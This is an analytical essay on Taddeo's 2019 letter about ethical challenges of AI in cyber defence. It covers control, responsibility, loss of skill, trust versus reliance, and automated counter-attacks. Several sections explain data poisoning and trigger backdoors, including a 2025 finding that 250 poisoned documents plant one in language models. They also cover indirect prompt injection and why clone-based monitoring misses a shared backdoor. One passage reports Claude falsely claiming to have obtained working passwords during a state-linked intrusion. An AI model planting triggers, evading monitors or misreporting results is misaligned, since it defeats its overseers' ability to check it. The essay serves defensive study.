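# Taddeo's "Three Ethical Challenges of Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity" (2019)

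## What the 2019 letter says and the terms it uses

*Three Ethical Challenges of Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* is a five-page letter by Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute. It appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2019 (volume 29, pages 187–191). The letter covers three ethical questions about using artificial intelligence to defend computer systems: who controls the software, who is responsible when it strikes back at an attacker, and what happens to the skills of the people whose work it takes over. It is an argument and includes no original experiment.

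This account of that argument comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, a 2021 report by a task force of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Taddeo sat on the task force's advisory board. The report's ethics section draws on the letter and on Taddeo's contribution to one of the task force's meetings, and it quotes one passage of the letter, on how automated counter-attacks might escalate.

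In a companion paper from November 2019, *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon (of the British defence ministry's science laboratory) and Luciano Floridi (of Oxford) argued that nobody should hand security tasks to an AI without keeping some control over it. CEPS uses both pieces, sometimes on the same page. It takes the ethical challenges from the letter, and takes the definitions of AI's uses in defence, the catalogue of attacks on AI, the distinction between trust and reliance, and the three safeguards from the November paper.

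### Three uses of AI in cyber defence

Security software used to work largely by comparing each file with a database of signatures, the fingerprints of known malware, and blocking the matches. This method fails against new malware, which is common. Taddeo and colleagues cite a Microsoft finding that, in 2018, six out of ten attacks used new kinds of malware and were over in under an hour. CEPS repeats a figure from the security firm Palo Alto Networks of about 592,000 new malware files a day. Both companies sell security products, so I would not rely on the exact numbers, but the weakness of signature matching doesn't depend on them.

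AI can help in three ways, which Taddeo and colleagues call the "3R": robustness, response and resilience.

System robustness is the protected system's capacity to keep behaving as expected when it receives erroneous inputs. AI improves it by testing software and repairing faults, ideally before anyone exploits them. One example in CEPS is Amazon's CodeGuru, an automated code reviewer released publicly in June 2020. Automated review is faster than the usual manual review by other programmers and can catch more bugs.

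System response is a system's capacity to act on its own against an attack. The system may patch the vulnerability, set out decoys to waste the attacker's time, or attack back. The usual example is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven AI systems competed, and according to *Artificial Intelligence Crime* they could find and patch their own vulnerabilities while probing and exploiting those of their rivals.

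System resilience is a system's capacity to withstand an attack. AI supports resilience by learning a network's ordinary behaviour and raising an alert when something departs from that behaviour, so it does not need a signature of the attacker's tools. In an interview with the Austrian magazine Report (2021), Taddeo gave the example of the British company Darktrace, whose software uses machine learning to identify the compromised parts of a system and quarantine them.

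Strictly, finding the compromised part is resilience and quarantining it is response, so a product that does both falls under two headings. The categories overlap elsewhere too. For CEPS, a robust system keeps working without changing its configuration, while a resilient one changes how it operates to keep working, but anomaly detection appears under both. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* defines the terms more simply, with robustness as averting attacks and resilience as enduring them.

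### The three challenges, and the use each belongs to

The first challenge is control, meaning who controls an AI that tests and repairs other software and how its owners can make sure that it behaves as they expect. The second is responsibility. Someone has to answer for what a system does when it responds to an attack by itself, and a run of automated counter-attacks could escalate into physical conflict. The third is skill, since analysts who leave a task entirely to a machine may no longer be able to do it when the machine fails. Even a good AI can cause this loss of skill, because the better it is, the more tempted analysts are to stop practising. According to CEPS, the letter claims that AI finds vulnerabilities and malware faster and more effectively than human analysts do.

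CEPS ties each challenge to one of the three uses. In a conference talk, Taddeo (2020) tied them together differently.

| Use of AI | Challenge according to CEPS | Challenge in the 2020 talk by Taddeo |
|---|---|---|
| System robustness | Control | Loss of skill, in software testing |
| System response | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| System resilience | Loss of skill, in threat detection | Privacy, because the AI monitors another system |

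The versions agree only in the middle row. CEPS credits its table to Taddeo's contribution to the task force, not to the letter, so the table can't show which version matches the letter. The letter's references give a hint in favour of the other version, since they include BehavioSec, a company offering continuous authentication through behavioural biometrics, which means checking who is at the keyboard by how that person behaves. This reference fits a worry about monitoring, but it would fit a plain example of anomaly detection just as well, so I don't think it decides the matter.

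The difference in pairings matters little. Earlier in the same talk, Taddeo illustrated the loss of skill with both software verification and anomaly detection, which suggests that the pairings are examples and not a theory about which use causes which harm. An analyst can get out of practice at either job. The more important difference is that CEPS's table omits privacy, so a reader who knows only that table would not learn that Taddeo connected threat detection with surveillance.

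### Robustness of the system and robustness of the AI

The word "robustness" has two meanings in this literature. Taddeo and colleagues first use it for the protected system, which AI can make more robust. A page later they use it for the defending AI, which may not be robust itself. The AI is robust if it keeps behaving as expected when someone attacks its data, inputs or model.

An organisation can gain the first and lack the second. The November paper gives the example of an AI that detects threats to a network, but whose owners cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden association that changes its behaviour only when a trigger appears. Whoever planted the backdoor could let one particular attack go undetected, while the detector might catch everything else and have a record that looks excellent.

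Taddeo and colleagues argue that the owners cannot fully test for this, because they would have to cover every possible disturbance of the inputs, and there are far too many. If each pixel in a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels can stay as it is or become one shade lighter or darker, the picture has 3^10,000 possible versions. That number has more than 4,700 digits, and a person would struggle to tell most of the versions apart.

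Testing a sample of inputs can estimate how often a system fails on typical inputs, but an attacker looks for the input that makes it fail. So although engineers never test everything and a decent sample is usually enough, a good laboratory result counts for less here than it would for a bridge. Taddeo and colleagues go further and hold that tests during design and development indicate only partly, if at all, how robust the AI will be once deployed.

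### How attackers compromise a defending AI

Earlier cyber-attacks mostly aimed to steal data or cause damage. An attack on an AI can instead aim to take control of the system and change what it does while it keeps running. Taddeo and colleagues single out three kinds of attack on AI.

Data poisoning happens during training. The attacker slips crafted false data in among the legitimate examples, and the model learns from both.

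Attackers can also manipulate a model's inputs once it is in use. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed surface, and an image classifier misclassified it as a rifle. Taddeo and colleagues classify this case as tampering with the model's categories, which seems to me slightly misleading, since the trick alters the object and leaves the model unchanged. They also mention specially made eyeglasses that cause an image-recognition system to misclassify the wearer. A similar trick might let an intruder through a door guarded by such a system without setting off an alarm.

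Backdoors often result from data poisoning, but they stay inactive until a trigger appears in the input. In the best-known experiment, researchers took pictures of stop signs with a special sticker, labelled them as speed-limit signs and added them to a training set. The model then read any stop sign with that sticker as a speed-limit sign. Without the sticker, the model behaves normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to suspect anything. CEPS adds a fourth attack, reverse engineering, in which the attacker works out the model's secret parameters and can then aim the other attacks better.

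Even a successful attack may leave few traces, because the reasons for a neural network's output are hard to reconstruct and a careful attacker needs to change the network's normal behaviour only slightly.

### How much false data an attacker needs

With this argument, Taddeo and colleagues report a study of a drug-dosage system in which attackers could change the dosage by 75.06% for half of the patients by adding 8% of erroneous data. CEPS gives the same figures and traces them to a 2018 paper by Jagielski and colleagues on poisoning regression models, which predict quantities such as a dose. In the 2020 talk, Taddeo said instead that the system gave wrong amounts to 75% or more of the patients, and the interview in Report has a similar version. Both mistake the size of the change for the share of patients affected, so the 2019 wording is the one to use.

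Eight per cent is about one record in twelve, which is a lot to insert unnoticed into a large dataset. For years, researchers on language models likewise assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study, which Anthropic describes as the largest investigation of data poisoning to date.

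The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each model read about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so larger models read proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team intended these documents to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

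The team measured success by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a text. Perplexity is higher for random tokens than for fluent prose, and the team counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The outcome hardly changed even though these shares differed by a factor of more than twenty, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion.

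Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again determined the result.

The 8% in the dosage attack is a share of records and the 0.00016% in the 2025 attack is a share of tokens, so the two figures don't show that poisoning has become 50,000 times easier. The attacks also differed in scope, since the dosage attack shifted a model's predictions for a large part of its patients, whereas the 2025 attack planted one narrow reaction to one phrase.

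Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, or for models above 13 billion parameters, which is well below the size of today's leading models. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, though Souly and colleagues had too few cases to say what makes a backdoor last. Anthropic also points out that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any document of theirs into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed.

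None of the 72 models in the study defended a network, so the study bears on Taddeo's argument indirectly. A security firm that builds a detector on a language model takes on whatever that model learned from the public web, and defenders can no longer assume that a large training set protects them. I think this strengthens the 2019 worry, though it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a security product this way.

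Language models have also introduced a weakness that the November paper does not list. *When Robots Go Phishing*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic policy institute, describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text or an email and the model cannot tell them from legitimate ones. This is a form of manipulated input, but it requires neither access to the training data nor changes to individual pixels. An AI used for defense is especially exposed because it has to read suspicious messages.

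## Who controls an AI system that protects other systems

Programmers normally check each other's repairs. When an AI finds a fault in a running server, then writes, tests and installs a patch, somebody still has to judge whether it did the job properly. The letter's challenge of control concerns who could make that judgment.

CEPS looks for an answer in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and in principal-agent theory, but finds little in either. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts important decisions about individuals that a machine makes alone, but organisations still have to decide where human control ends. The article is also a poor fit, because patching a mail server isn't a decision about an individual. Principal-agent theory deals with owners who hire managers whose interests differ from their own. Owners can offer a bonus, keep control of the budget or groom a successor, and hardly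 any of this works on software. But the comparison leaves out the people behind the software, who have interests of their own. A contract can influence the supplier but not an attacker who has planted a backdoor, so the owner also needs some way of checking the AI itself.

### The argument against trust

Taddeo and colleagues wrote the companion paper while governments and standards bodies were drafting rules for AI. The International Organization for Standardization had begun work on assessing the robustness of neural networks, and American and Chinese bodies planned to publish by the end of 2019. The EU had told its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to prepare certification schemes, with a list of goals that did not mention AI. Taddeo and colleagues thought that these efforts shared a mistaken aim, which was to get people to trust AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

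1. To trust an AI with a task is to delegate the task with little or no control over how the AI does it.
2. Trust is justified only if the owner can assess the AI's trustworthiness, meaning the probability that it behaves as expected and the risk if it doesn't.
3. In cybersecurity nobody can make that assessment. Good past behaviour cannot rule out a dormant backdoor, and nobody can test every disturbance of the inputs.
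4. So trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted. Owners may still delegate tasks to it, provided that they keep some control, and this is what the paper calls reliance.

The definitions go back to Taddeo's 2010 paper *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, which describes software agents that trade or exchange data with one another. Each agent calculates another's success rate at a given kind of task and trusts it only if the rate exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that delegating the task is no riskier than doing it oneself. A trusted agent then works unsupervised, and the point of trusting it is to save the effort of supervision. The success rate applies to only one kind of task, because an agent that is good at collecting customer data may be bad at keeping it private.

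The third premise gives a reason to doubt this score. Suppose a threat detector has judged a million files and got 999,900 right, a score of 0.9999. It would have the same score if it had a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared. The record is equally likely with or without a backdoor, so it gives the owner no reason to revise their initial suspicion, and another million such files wouldn't help. In 2010 Taddeo compared trustworthiness to the founding date under a shop's name, which customers take as a sign that the good work will continue. The 2019 argument is that a good record is little evidence of future performance once somebody may have tampered with the system.

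### Testing the premises

The first premise is the least natural of the three. A parent can trust a babysitter and still phone home to check. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sorts philosophers' accounts of trust into three groups, and none of them defines trust by the absence of checks. On every account, people who trust somebody have confidence in them, think them competent and are vulnerable to what they do. The rational account adds nothing more, so it treats trust as a kind of prediction. On the affective account the trusted person must also act out of goodwill, and on the normative account out of obligation, which is why a failure can be a betrayal and not just a disappointment. Checking excludes trust only when it guarantees the outcome, because there is then nothing left to trust anyone for.

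Ryan also concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, though for a different reason. In Ryan's view, an AI has no feelings and cannot be held responsible, so what the rational account calls trust is only reliance. Better testing would not change that conclusion, but it could change the position of Taddeo and colleagues, who object to unsupervised delegation only as long as nobody can estimate the risk. They also use "trust" differently. Someone who switches on a detector and never checks it again relies on it in Ryan's sense but trusts it in Taddeo's. Ryan treats judgements of reliability as predictions from past performance, and a dormant backdoor makes those predictions unreliable too. The system therefore still needs control to be safe, even if the relationship is called reliance.

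Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" against the objection that trust requires human features. They find two unwarranted assumptions in this objection, one about how trust in AI relates to trust between people and one about whether talk of trusting AI is literal. They argue that dropping either assumption makes the phrase meaningful again. This may well answer Ryan, but it does not affect the 2019 argument, because Taddeo never made trust depend on human feelings. The agents in the 2010 model have none.

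Taddeo and colleagues' disagreement with the standards bodies is partly about the meaning of "trust". They define trust as excluding monitoring, so they hold that a standard aimed at trust gives up monitoring. The European Commission's expert group did not use that definition, and in 2019 it listed human oversight among its requirements for trustworthy AI.

A more serious problem is that the third premise seems to apply to people too. A bank can't rule out that a guard with twenty clean years started taking money from burglars last month, and it can't test the guard in every situation. If nobody may trust what they can't fully assess, the bank shouldn't trust anyone. Guards do have a reason to stay honest, since they go to prison if caught, and a corrupt guard affects only one bank, while a backdoor in a widely sold detector affects every customer at once. Banks already supervise their guards,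 and these differences are good reasons to supervise an AI more closely, but they don't show that assessment is possible for guards and impossible for AI.

Joanna Bryson, an ethicist who wrote another section of the CEPS report, disputes how much the opacity of neural networks matters. Nobody can explain every weight in a network, but people chose the model, the data and the tests used to decide when it was good enough to release, and auditors can examine all those choices. Such an audit should catch sloppy engineering, but it is much less likely to catch a few hundred poisoned documents in a training set drawn from the public web.

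Reliance also requires probability estimates, though weaker ones. Let *p* be the probability that the AI fails, *L* the damage if nobody stops the failure, and *c* the share of failures that supervisors catch before they do harm. The expected loss is *pL* without supervision and *p*(1 − *c*)*L* with it, plus the cost of the supervisors. If *c* is 0.9, supervision cuts the expected damage to a tenth, whatever *p* is. An owner who has no idea of *p* can therefore know that supervision is safer, but not whether the remaining damage is acceptable. It is also hard to estimate *c* when an attacker has designed the failure to escape notice.

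Taddeo and colleagues want controls that fit the risk, but they don't explain how to measure a risk they say cannot be assessed. One solution is to assume that the AI will fail (*p* = 1) and keep the potential loss (*L*) small by limiting what it can change. On that assumption, an AI that can propose patches for a water utility but not install them is fairly safe to use, while one that can rewrite the pump controls may not be, even with a supervisor watching.

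### Checking the work instead of the worker

For some tasks, an owner can verify the result regardless of who produced it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A formal proof is a long chain of small steps. A proof checker, which is an ordinary program and not a neural network, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a faulty proof even if the author is a model with a backdoor. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No human will read them all, or needs to, because the checker verifies every step.

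Such proofs used to take experts years. The best-known example, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed in the libraries for years, and in some cases it patched the code before proving anything about it.

The result weakens the argument that nobody can assess robustness because nobody can test every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries. They establish that for any input under 64 MB, the program will end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so they can't be tested one by one, but the proofs cover all of them.

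But this guarantee holds only for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and it applies to real machines only if they match the model. It also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If an AI repairs a login library and slips in a master password, the program accepts the password and ends normally, so the no-crash proof still holds. To rule out master passwords, the owner has to state their absence as a separate property and have a proof of that too.

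Threat detection is much harder to verify by proof. Proving that a detector catches all malicious traffic would require a formal definition of malicious traffic, and with that definition there would be little need for a detector that learns from examples. The 123 libraries are ordinary code, and nobody proved anything about Claude itself. In the CEPS report, Taddeo notes that formal validation is harder to achieve for AI systems. Proofs therefore help most with system robustness, where the AI produces software. For detection and response, the owner has to supervise the AI instead.

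### In-house development

Taddeo proposes three safeguards and wants all of them in place wherever AI protects national security, defence or critical infrastructure. She accepts that smaller firms may manage only some because of the cost.

The first is that reliable suppliers should build their models in house, and should collect, check and store the training data themselves. Many attacks on AI exploit rented services. A breach at a cloud provider can give an attacker both the model and its training data. "In house" refers to the supplier, so a power company could still buy its detector, provided that the seller had not assembled it from other people's models.

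That condition has become hard to meet. Only a few companies can train a leading language model, and a security firm that wants one normally builds on theirs, which was trained on unchecked data. A firm can still train a small anomaly detector on a customer's own network logs, which comes close to what Taddeo and colleagues had in mind, but that detector can't read a suspicious email and explain what is wrong with it. In practice, buyers must choose between a capable model of uncertain origin and a limited one with a known history. For a narrow job such as spotting odd traffic at a power station, the limited one may well be the better choice.

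Developing a system in house doesn't protect it from insiders. In the CEPS report, Bryson points out that anyone from a single developer to a company director might insert something that compromises the system, and that carelessly chosen software libraries can introduce backdoors.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, one AI attacks another. The attacker searches for inputs that the defender gets wrong, the developers train the defender on those inputs, and the attacker searches again. This makes the defender more robust and reveals some of its weaknesses before a real enemy finds them.

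Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that how much an AI system improves through adversarial training depends on the quality of the attacking model. A system trained against a weak attacker learns little, and its owners may trust it too much. Taddeo and colleagues therefore want standards to require adversarial training and set a minimum quality for the attacking model. Attackers can change their methods within hours, so this minimum would need constant revision, which would be difficult because committees can take years to agree on a standard.

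Backdoors are the hardest case. A trigger might be five particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10^23 such sequences, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about ten billion years. A clever search does far better than blind guessing, but if it finds nothing, the owner still can't tell whether the model has no backdoor or the search was too weak.

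### Comparison with a clone

As the third safeguard, Taddeo and colleagues insist on monitoring the AI continuously while it is in use, rather than at intervals. The provider keeps a clone of the deployed AI in controlled conditions and regularly subjects it to mock attacks to establish how the AI normally behaves. If the deployed system departs from this baseline by more than a set threshold, an alarm goes off. The version in the 2021 CEPS report also allowed "punctual checks", presumably meaning spot checks, which can easily miss a backdoor that opens for one minute a year.

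The main difficulty is that a clone of a model with a backdoor has the same backdoor. If both systems receive an input containing the trigger, they make the same mistake and the comparison shows perfect agreement. If the clone receives only its own exercises, the provider can compare only overall behaviour, such as the share of files each system blocks. One missed attack will not change that share noticeably.

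A clone is better at revealing changes made after the copying. If an attacker alters the deployed model or poisons the new data it learns from, the two systems will start to respond differently to the same input. A clone could also reveal an older backdoor if the provider gave it a cleaned version of the same traffic, for example with files converted to another format and hidden data removed. If the cleaning destroyed the trigger, the clone would block a file that the deployed system let through. This would take some luck, because the provider wouldn't know in advance what the trigger looks like.

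The provider must also decide how many disagreements between the live system and its clone should raise an alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector makes one million decisions a day and its clone disagrees harmlessly on 0.1% of them because the live system has gone on learning. At a zero threshold, every disagreement raises an alert, which makes 1,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 83 hours, or the full-time work of more than ten analysts. If the provider instead sets the threshold at 2,000 disagreements a day, analysts no longer have to review the harmless ones, but an attacker who needs to change only one decision will never trigger an alert. The daily total would vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, so one extra disagreement would not stand out.

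Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that systems which meet the first two requirements should rarely diverge, so a zero threshold may work for them. This is plausible for a model that has stopped learning, since identical copies given the same inputs should nearly always agree, but less plausible for the self-learning systems the paper mostly discusses. Their provider can replace the clone with a new copy of the live model every night, which keeps disagreements rare but also copies the effects of any poisoned data from that day. If the provider doesn't update the clone, harmless disagreements accumulate.

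A second detector from a different supplier, trained on different data, would be less likely to share a backdoor with the first. But the two would also disagree far more often for harmless reasons, and someone would have to explain each disagreement. A defence ministry may find the added security worth the extra work.

### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act promotes "trustworthy" AI but requires control over high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, with measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs where appropriate, and other articles require risk management and human oversight. Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed the main high-risk deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without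 changing the duties; a second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the lawmakers delayed the deadlines without fixing anything. For defensive AI, an exception in the 2024 text matters more than the delay. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, but recital 55 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A detector that only guards a power grid's computers will therefore probably escape these duties even after 2027, although Taddeo and colleagues wanted all three safeguards applied in full to critical infrastructure.

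## Automated responses to attacks: responsibility and escalation

A defending AI can act on its owner's network or on someone else's. On its owner's network, it can patch a flaw, cut off an infected machine, or steer the attacker into a honeypot, a computer set up to look like a valuable target. CEPS describes honeypots that adapt to the attacker's moves and so reveal the attacker's skills and tools. Microsoft's Project Ire, a proof of concept from August 2025, takes suspicious software apart and blocks malware without human input, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*.

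These measures can go wrong too. An AI that isolates the wrong server may stop a factory, but the owner chose to run the AI, bears most of the damage, and can usually reconnect the server. A counter-attack breaks into a machine whose owner has agreed to nothing, may live in another country, and may use the machine for something unknown to the defender. Responsibility is therefore hardest to assign for counter-attacks. Policy terms tend to blur this difference. Taddeo and Floridi's *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race* (2018) describes the "active" cyber defence that the US has used since 2012 as including both setting out decoys and breaking into a hacker's system to delete data.

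The usual reason for automating a response is speed. CEPS repeats a claim by the security firm McAfee that some major attacks take effect in four minutes on average, and it accepts that adding a human decision causes delay. Speed is a good reason to isolate infected machines automatically, but a much weaker reason to strike back automatically. Once the AI has contained the attack, a person can take an hour to decide what to do about the attacker. Isolation doesn't help against a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, but the victim's internet provider can often filter that traffic without attacking anyone.

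### The escalation argument

The passage of the letter that CEPS quotes contains an argument in four steps:

1. AI refines its strategies and launches more aggressive counter-operations.
2. These operations escape the users' control and go beyond what the designers intended.
3. The other side answers, and the attacks and responses intensify.
4. The exchange turns into kinetic conflict, meaning the use of physical force.

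Machines can attack each other without human help, as the systems in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge did (CEPS misdates the contest to 2014). But DARPA had isolated the network from the internet, so the systems could not harm bystanders, and we can learn little from the contest about how such a fight would go on the internet.

In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the competing systems no longer attacked each other. Seven finalists built systems that searched open-source software for flaws DARPA had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, and they also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. These results are good evidence for automated repair, but they don't test retaliation because the systems had no opponents.

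Better evidence about attacks comes from actual intrusions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. A counter-attacking AI with the same weakness might wrongly report that it had found the attacker.

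There is less evidence that such systems become more aggressive with each round. In the companion paper, Taddeo and colleagues present this as a possibility and cite a 2017 press release about a product from the security company DarkLight. But *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) cites the same press release for systems with a "playbook" of predetermined responses, which restricts them to known actions. A system restricted in this way can't devise a worse response than those in its playbook, though it can repeat a bad one very quickly.

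Even without AI, software can do more damage than its makers planned. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes Russia's NotPetya malware as recklessly causing havoc around the world, and Taddeo and Floridi put the immediate damage to Merck, Maersk and FedEx at about $300 million each. So the second step is plausible, though NotPetya was an attack, not an automated response to one.

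The evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from conflicts that people directed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) states that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated beyond it. The optimists described in *The Escalation Inversion* point out that attacks on Britain's health service and Ukraine's power grid drew no armed response. The nearest exception is from May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

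Nobody has publicly documented a case of an automated counter-attack leading to escalation. Governments keep these operations secret, so smaller cases may have gone unreported, but a war that started this way would be hard to hide. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, call fighting between AI systems "emerging and/or anticipated". The idea that such fighting could lead to physical conflict remains conjecture.

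### Why states hold back, and whether software would

Whether an exchange escalates depends on how severe each response is compared with the attack it answers. Suppose, for illustration, that each response does 20% more damage than the one before. The 20th response then does about 38 times the damage of the original attack. If each response instead does 20% less damage, the 20th does about 1% of the original damage. Speed doesn't change these results, but it affects whether anyone can intervene. Twenty responses take nearly five months at one a week, which gives diplomats time to stop the exchange, but only 20 minutes at one a minute.

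Tim Stevens, who heads the cyber security research group at King's College London, thinks states are generally reluctant to escalate network skirmishes. According to War on the Rocks, this is partly because governments fear retaliation if an operation turns deadly, they learn one another's limits over time, and leaders under pressure can order a cyber operation instead of using force. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* adds the example of China, which, according to a US assessment, could launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious crisis, most likely over Taiwan.

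In the same interview, European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Stevens cautions that software doesn't think like people. This matters because each of these reasons depends on a person who worries about the consequences. An automated system limits its responses only if somebody has designed it to, for example by capping their severity. If both sides had such a cap, the 38-fold growth in the example could not happen. The letter's argument therefore applies mainly to systems that choose their own responses without a fixed limit.

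People would probably still control the last step, such as ordering an air strike after 20 minutes of automated attacks. They would be as reluctant as usual to order one unless the attacks had already killed people. An Atlantic Council workshop report found that military AI can worsen existing risks of accidents and unintended escalation. On the use of tailored nuclear weapons, however, it found that the target, physical damage and casualties mattered, not the use of AI as such.

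Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general, objects that AI might equally deter war, as nuclear weapons seem to have done. He made the point alongside Taddeo on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* The comparison works poorly for cyber-attacks because nuclear deterrence relies on knowing who launched the missile, and a hacker can hide by working through other people's computers.

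### A strike on a hijacked hospital server

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described a programme called MonsterMind that would detect cyber-attacks and strike back without human involvement. He warned that somebody in China could make an attack look Russian, and then "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital" (Reuters, *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden*, 2014). The programme was still "in the works", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

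Suppose an attacker hijacks a server in a foreign hospital and uses it to attack a power grid. The grid's automated defence, which the government runs, traces the traffic to the server and wipes it, deleting the hospital's test results. The AI correctly identified the source of the attack, so better tracing would not have prevented the harm.

A hospital is one of the clearest examples of an illegitimate target. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that states could list such targets using the EU's existing criteria for identifying infrastructure that needs protection, such as health systems and water supplies, and declare them off limits. But the list helps only if the defender knows what a server is for, and an internet address often doesn't reveal that. A cautious rule against striking any machine the defender can't identify would rule out most automated counter-attacks, because attackers tend to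 work through other people's machines.

The strike can be proportionate in one sense but not in another. Wiping one server to stop an attack on a power grid seems a measured reply, but the laws of war compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. The 2021 defence principles acknowledge that this comparison is difficult to make when the damage is to data or services. A test result has little value as a file, but a surgeon may need it within the hour. Hospital disruption can also be extensive. Taddeo and Floridi report that the WannaCry malware led Britain's health service to cancel 20,000 appointments in 2017. An AI with access only to network traffic cannot estimate such harm.

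The case also tests the companion paper's suggestion that AI could help defenders respond to anonymous attacks, because it can act without identifying the attacker. Taddeo and Floridi made the claim more strongly in 2018, writing that the AI could neutralise the source "so that attacks can be punished". In the hospital case, the strike may stop the attack, but it punishes the hospital, while the attacker loses a hijacked server and can hijack another. Worse, anyone who wants to harm a hospital could launch an attack from its server to provoke the other country's defences into striking it.

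Acting without attribution makes sense when the response stays on the defender's own network. The defender can block traffic from the hospital without knowing who sent it, and can then warn the hospital that somebody has broken in. Punishment does require attribution, which the 2021 paper seems to recognise when it refers to NATO punishing "(attributed) attacks".

### Who answers for the strike

CEPS asks how to assign responsibility for autonomous responses but does not answer the question. The 2021 paper holds that only humans can be morally responsible for what an AI does, and offers two ways of deciding which humans are responsible.

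The linear approach assigns responsibility along the chain of command. Whoever decided to deploy the system is responsible for the result, even if nobody could have predicted it, as long as they had adequate information about how the system works and how it might fail. In the hospital case, an official who switched on the defence knowing that it might hit hijacked civilian servers is responsible for the lost test results. If the supplier had concealed that risk, the official has a partial excuse. Because responsibility depends on having this information, officials have a reason to avoid learning about the risks, which is presumably why the paper also calls for training.

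The radial approach applies to unintended harm caused by several actions, each harmless in itself. Everyone in the network that designed, developed and deployed the AI is held fully responsible, whether or not they were careless. Taddeo and colleagues compare this to strict liability in law, where a company may have to pay for damage without being at fault. The aim is to make everyone more careful, not to punish them. The hospital's own technicians, who may have left the server unpatched, would not belong to that network, and the hijacker is still guilty in the ordinary sense.

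Strict liability works well for compensation, since a company can insure itself and pay for damage that wasn't its fault. Moral blame is harder to assign this way, and Taddeo later sounded less sure about doing so. In an interview about her 2024 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Taddeo and Sutcliffe, 2025), she said that moral responsibility cannot be attributed where there is no intention, and that defence needs a new way of attributing it that is justified and fair. On that view, the 2021 solution is at best incomplete. In the hospital case, the state that ran the defence could reasonably pay for the damage at once, and an inquiry could decide afterwards whether anyone deserves blame. Stevens makes a similar point about diplomacy, arguing that a state can't answer an aggrieved party by blaming a machine.

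### International limits

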